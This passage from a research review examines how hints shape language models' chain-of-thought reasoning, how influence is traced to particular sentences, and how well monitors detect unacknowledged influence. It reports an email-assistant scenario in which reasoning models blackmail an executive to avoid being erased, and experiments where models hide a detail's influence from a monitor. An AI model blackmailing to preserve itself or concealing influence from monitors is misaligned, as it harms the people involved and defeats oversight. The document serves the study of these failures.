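Both transplant studies used a distilled model, which learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that distilled models use their written reasoning differently from other models. The researchers compared each model's answers before and after reasoning, on questions about common sense, law-school-style logic, graduate-level science and other topics.

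| Type of model | Models tested | Answer changed after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 32B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65% |
| Instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, Llama-8B | 25% |
| Trained to reason by reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | 24% |

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested the next smaller and next larger versions of the 14B model from the transplant studies, but not the 14B model itself. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) likewise finds that explicit reasoning improves the answers of distilled models more than those of the full DeepSeek-R1. In the distilled models, answer tokens also attend strongly to reasoning tokens.

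The 65% figure may overstate how often the reasoning overturns a real preference. Distilled models were much less certain than the others before reasoning, so many of their first answers may have been close to guesses. Even so, a model that starts without a firm answer has to form one later, and the most obvious source is the text it writes.

The difference also appears with hints. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a professor's opinion or a metadata answer to the prompt and forced an answer after each step. They looked at cases where the model had switched to the hinted option. In the smaller distilled models, confidence in that option often rose during the reasoning, even when the trace didn't acknowledge the hint. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, confidence generally started high and stayed high, even when the trace did acknowledge the hint.

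Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's confidence in its final answer hardly changed as it reasoned through StrategyQA questions without hints. On the same dataset, Zaman and Srivastava found that metadata hints had a negative text-carried effect on the model, which kept the hinted answer when three dots replaced its reasoning. A transplant study on Qwen3-32B might therefore find that much less of the hint's influence passes through the text than in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

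QwQ-32B's confidence shifted more during reasoning even when its answer didn't change, and Qwen3-32B's confidence was less stable on the graduate-level science questions. So the models don't differ only by whether they were distilled. Harder questions also seem to make some models rely more on what they write.

A flat curve of forced answers doesn't show that the text has no influence, because the hint was still in the prompt. The text might still change the answer of a copy of the model that hasn't seen the hint, and only a transplant would show this. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that, without hints, the confidence of distilled models often jumped near the end of the reasoning, frequently at the last step. This is further reason to suspect that the late rise with medical answer hints is partly the ordinary behaviour of a distilled model.

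## Can the bias be traced to particular steps?

Researchers can often find a sentence that matters in a hinted trace, but which one they find depends on what they look for. They might look for the step where the hint most changes what the model writes, the step that most changes the answer, or the step whose removal would undo the hint's effect. These can be three different sentences, and if the hint's influence builds up gradually, perhaps none of them is the mistake.

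### Three meanings of locating a bias

Suppose a model is given the temple-mound question with a hint for (B) Hohokam and writes the three sentences below. The model answers (B) 12% of the time without the hint and 57% of the time with it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Sentence | Chance of this sentence without the hint, and with it | Rate of (B) after it, with no hint in the prompt | Rate of (B) if its content never appears, with the hint in the prompt |
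|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me start with the Hohokam." | 4%, 40% | 15% (up 3 points) | 54% |
| "I think people called them the temple-mound builders." | 10%, 15% | 60% (up 45 points) | 48% |
| "Mississippian is too broad a label, so I can rule it out." | 70%, 75% | 78% (up 18 points) | 14% |

The hint makes the opening sentence ten times as likely, but that sentence hardly affects the answer. The false claim about the name affects it most. Keeping that claim out of the trace has little effect, because the hint is still in the prompt and the model gives another reason for choosing the Hohokam. The rate returns almost to its baseline only when the model never rules out Mississippian and so has to compare the two cultures.

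The change in wording is the cheapest of these to measure. With an open model, a researcher can compute the probability of each sentence in a finished trace with and without the hint, which takes no new continuations. The ratios multiply:

q(trace) / p(trace) = 10 × 1.5 × 1.07 ≈ 16

This trace is 16 times as likely with the hint as without it, mostly because of the opening sentence. So the ratio is good evidence of which prompt the model received, but the sentence that contributes most to the ratio may have had little effect on the answer.

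The hint's contribution at each step is the change in a sentence's probability multiplied by the sentence's effect on the answer. This comes to about 1 point for the opening sentence, 2.5 for the false claim and 3 for the dismissal of Mississippian. One sentence stands out in each column of the table, but the hint's average contribution is spread over all three.

None of the three measures reliably predicts the others, since a necessary step may not change the probability of an answer at all. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. The model reaches the right result from any point in its trace, but might fail if it were prevented from computing an intermediate value.

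Even perfect measurements of this kind wouldn't prove that the hint changed a particular run, because the rates describe the whole set of runs. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* adds that the share of hinted answers attributed to the hint, here (57 − 12) / 57 or 79%, is only a lower bound. The hint may also have influenced runs that would have ended at (B) anyway.

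### What each pattern implies

If a hint's influence builds up gradually, the trace has no single faulty sentence to correct. Macar and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to pinpoint one "lie" in such a trace. Fixing one biased choice leaves the others in place, so the safest remedy is to remove the hint and regenerate the whole trace.

A bias can be hard to separate from the reasoning around it, as an experiment on thyroid diagnoses shows. Among cases where the patient's sex had a clear effect on Qwen3-8B, it influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the reasoning almost never mentioned this influence. The researchers took traces written without the patient's sex and added it only at the point where the model had settled on an answer, keeping the earlier text and internal states fixed. This reproduced only about 7% of the total effect. The patient's sex therefore had most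 of its effect while the model was reasoning, but the result doesn't show whether it biased many steps slightly or a few steps strongly.

An abrupt shift is easier to repair because researchers can go back to just before the decisive sentence and have the model rewrite it, preferably with the hint removed, since the model may otherwise write the same thing again. Duszenko's sycophantic anchors would be good sentences to try this on, if a recount confirms them.

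Many wrong answers cannot be traced to a single sentence, even without a hint. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode on reached 59% of its wrong answers to maths problems by a gradual climb and 24% by a sudden one. With that mode off, sudden climbs were more common, at 48 to 56% of wrong answers across three model sizes.

If the hint stays in the prompt, there may be no turning point. In the same study, Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 personal disputes, with and without a cue that favoured an unpopular verdict. At least one step lastingly changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% of responses with it. The model agreed with the cue 95% of the time, so there was little left for the reasoning to change. If those traces were placed after the prompt without the cue, the chance of the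 final answer might still rise over the trace, because the answer would no longer be available from the prompt.

With evidence hints like those in the medical study, the influence appeared early, so a reader should check what the model assumes about the symptoms before it starts comparing diagnoses. With answer hints, the influence appeared late, so a reader should check whether the conclusion goes further than the reasoning before it. For example, the model might treat two diagnoses as equally likely for a page and then choose one without a new argument. That is a flaw whatever caused it, but it doesn't prove there was a hint, since models also settle on an answer late without one.

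### Why deleting a sentence can mislead

Deleting a suspicious sentence and checking whether the answer changes is a simple test, but it can miss a sentence that mattered, because the model can write the same content again a few lines later.

Macar and colleagues measured this in a scenario where a model works as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that an executive plans to erase it that afternoon and that the executive is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and calculated what they call the resilience of each sentence:

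1. Remove the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest to it in meaning.
3. If the two are similar enough, add one to the score, move to the new sentence and repeat.
4. Stop when the idea no longer comes back, or after a fixed number of rounds.

They then compared the outcomes with and without the idea. Ordinary counterfactual importance requires only that the replacement for a sentence S says something different. Their stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, also requires that the idea stays out of everything that follows. With D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier:

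counterfactual importance = D(outcomes if the replacement differs from S ‖ outcomes with S)

counterfactual++ importance = D(outcomes if S and its content never appear ‖ outcomes with S)

The ordinary measure gave similar values for every type of sentence, but the stricter one showed differences between them. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after roughly one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the outcome, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect. The survival statements seem to have been closer to a justification than a cause, though a reader looking for the motive would probably have picked them. Macar and colleagues don't treat this as proof that self-preservation played no part, since their method can't detect a motive that acts only through internal states.

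A hint experiment would need to adapt the measure. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* points out that this kind of divergence doesn't show which answers became more or less likely, and that it can grow when probability moves between two irrelevant answers. The change in how often the model gives the hinted answer would be more informative.

Keeping an idea out of the whole trace also creates a selection problem. Suppose a model that is going to answer (B) nearly always claims at some point that the Hohokam were the temple-mound builders. The continuations without that claim will then mostly be ones that were going to answer (A), perhaps for an unrelated reason. Comparing them with the original would overstate the claim's effect on the answer.

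The test is also hardest for the sentences a model is most likely to write, because there may be very few continuations without them. If the model writes a sentence 95% of the time, 100 attempts yield about five alternatives, and a rate near 50% estimated from those five has a standard error of about 22 points. Even fewer remain if the idea must not reappear later in the trace.

### Handwritten edits and resampled sentences

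Researchers can replace or insert a sentence instead of deleting one. Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences by hand, took some from other traces, and resampled others. To resample, they had the model generate many candidates at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning. They repeated the comparison on maths problems. The table shows how the inserted sentences affected the text right after them.

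| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Maths: no effect | Maths: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten and resampled sentences changed the model's immediate plan about equally often, but only the resampled ones had much effect on the outcome, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The model apparently often responded to a handwritten doubt and then returned to its earlier plan. Inserted sentences chosen with the help of the model's own token probabilities still had less effect than resampled ones.

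On maths problems, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. An exam question about archaeology could behave like either case. Macar and colleagues didn't run the resilience, counterfactual++ or editing tests on hinted questions, so we don't know how well these methods would locate a hint's influence.

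Other experiments show that models often recover from a sentence inserted into their reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered one step in correct traces from nine open reasoning models, including the 14B model from the transplant studies. Some changes added a false fact or a wrong inference. The models usually still reached the right answer, though less reliably when the change came early. They recovered partly because every model had already solved the problems, which covered maths, science and logic.

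Expressions of doubt such as "wait" helped the models recover. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the traces, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell. Hinted traces contain fewer such expressions, so a model might correct a false statement in a clean trace but not in a hinted one. Inserting the same false sentence into both kinds of trace would test this. Until someone runs this test, a model's recovery from an inserted error is weak evidence that the errors in its hinted traces are harmless.

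### How well can readers detect a silent hint?

Most readers of a trace can't resample it, and they may not know what the hint was. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested GPT-4.1-mini as a monitor under these conditions. They gave it the medical question without the hint, along with either the reasoning trace or the visible response, and had it rate how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. They then compared its ratings for runs that adopted the hinted answer with its ratings for unhinted runs.

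The main measure is AUROC, the same score as the AUC used for probes, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was 0.05 to 0.22 lower for silent cases, where the text didn't mention the hint, than for cases that mentioned it. This held for every model, type of text and monitor prompt tested. For the 14B model's traces, AUROC was 0.78 when the trace mentioned the hint and 0.59 when it didn't.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also gave the monitor a list of warning signs, including a conclusion that goes beyond what the reasoning supports and an early choice that the model then defends despite contrary findings. With the threshold set so that 5% of unhinted runs raised a false alarm, this guidance increased detection from 46% to 78% for traces from gpt-oss-120b, and from 18% to 41% for the 14B model. They wrote the guidance using the same data they tested it on, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases.

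The 78% is also weak evidence about silent influence, because only 29 of the roughly 1,400 hinted gpt-oss-120b traces were silent. On those 29, guidance raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.77. On the 14B model's 208 silent traces, the AUROC barely changed (0.59 without guidance and 0.58 with it).

A monitor can miss a detail's influence on a model even when it is told what to look for. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, told a monitor based on GPT-5 exactly which detail might have influenced each of seven reasoning models. When the prompt instructed a model to act on the detail and hide this, the monitor detected 60 to 94% of the resulting changes in behaviour. When the same detail was only a passing remark, detection fell by 41 to 46 points in two of the four kinds of task. In one task, detection rose from 12 to 51%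 when the model had to connect several facts to see what the detail implied. This fits the idea that a detail can influence a model without showing up in its chain of thought only if the model doesn't need to work out the implications in writing.

Word counts pick up some of what readers miss, but the word-frequency classifier mentioned earlier is only 65 to 75% accurate, which is too weak for judging individual traces. If one trace in ten were hinted and the classifier were right 70% of the time on both hinted and unhinted traces, only about 21% of the traces it flagged would be hinted. It also ignores word order, so it can't locate the influence within a trace. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments, probes trained on internal states did better than a language model reading the text, but probes require access to the model.

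### Can readers find the step that matters?

Finding the decisive step is harder than judging the trace as a whole. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes two similar remarks in a model's solution to a geometry problem. Wondering whether it had made an error in setting up the problem had no effect on the model's chance of reaching the final answer, but wondering whether the error was in the coordinates of a point raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

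The study then tested language models as judges on maths solutions that Qwen3-1.7B had written without hints and with its reasoning mode off. Only 1.8% of steps had a clear effect on the final answer. The best judge without special training scored one-ninth of the highest score that sampling noise in the measurements would have allowed. Models trained for the task did better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where 55 to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, compared with 8 to 16% on correct solutions.

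In wrong solutions, the consequential step was often the one where the model stated its answer, which is easy to recognise without understanding how the model got there. The higher figure is therefore less encouraging for hinted traces than it may seem, even though they usually end in a wrong answer.
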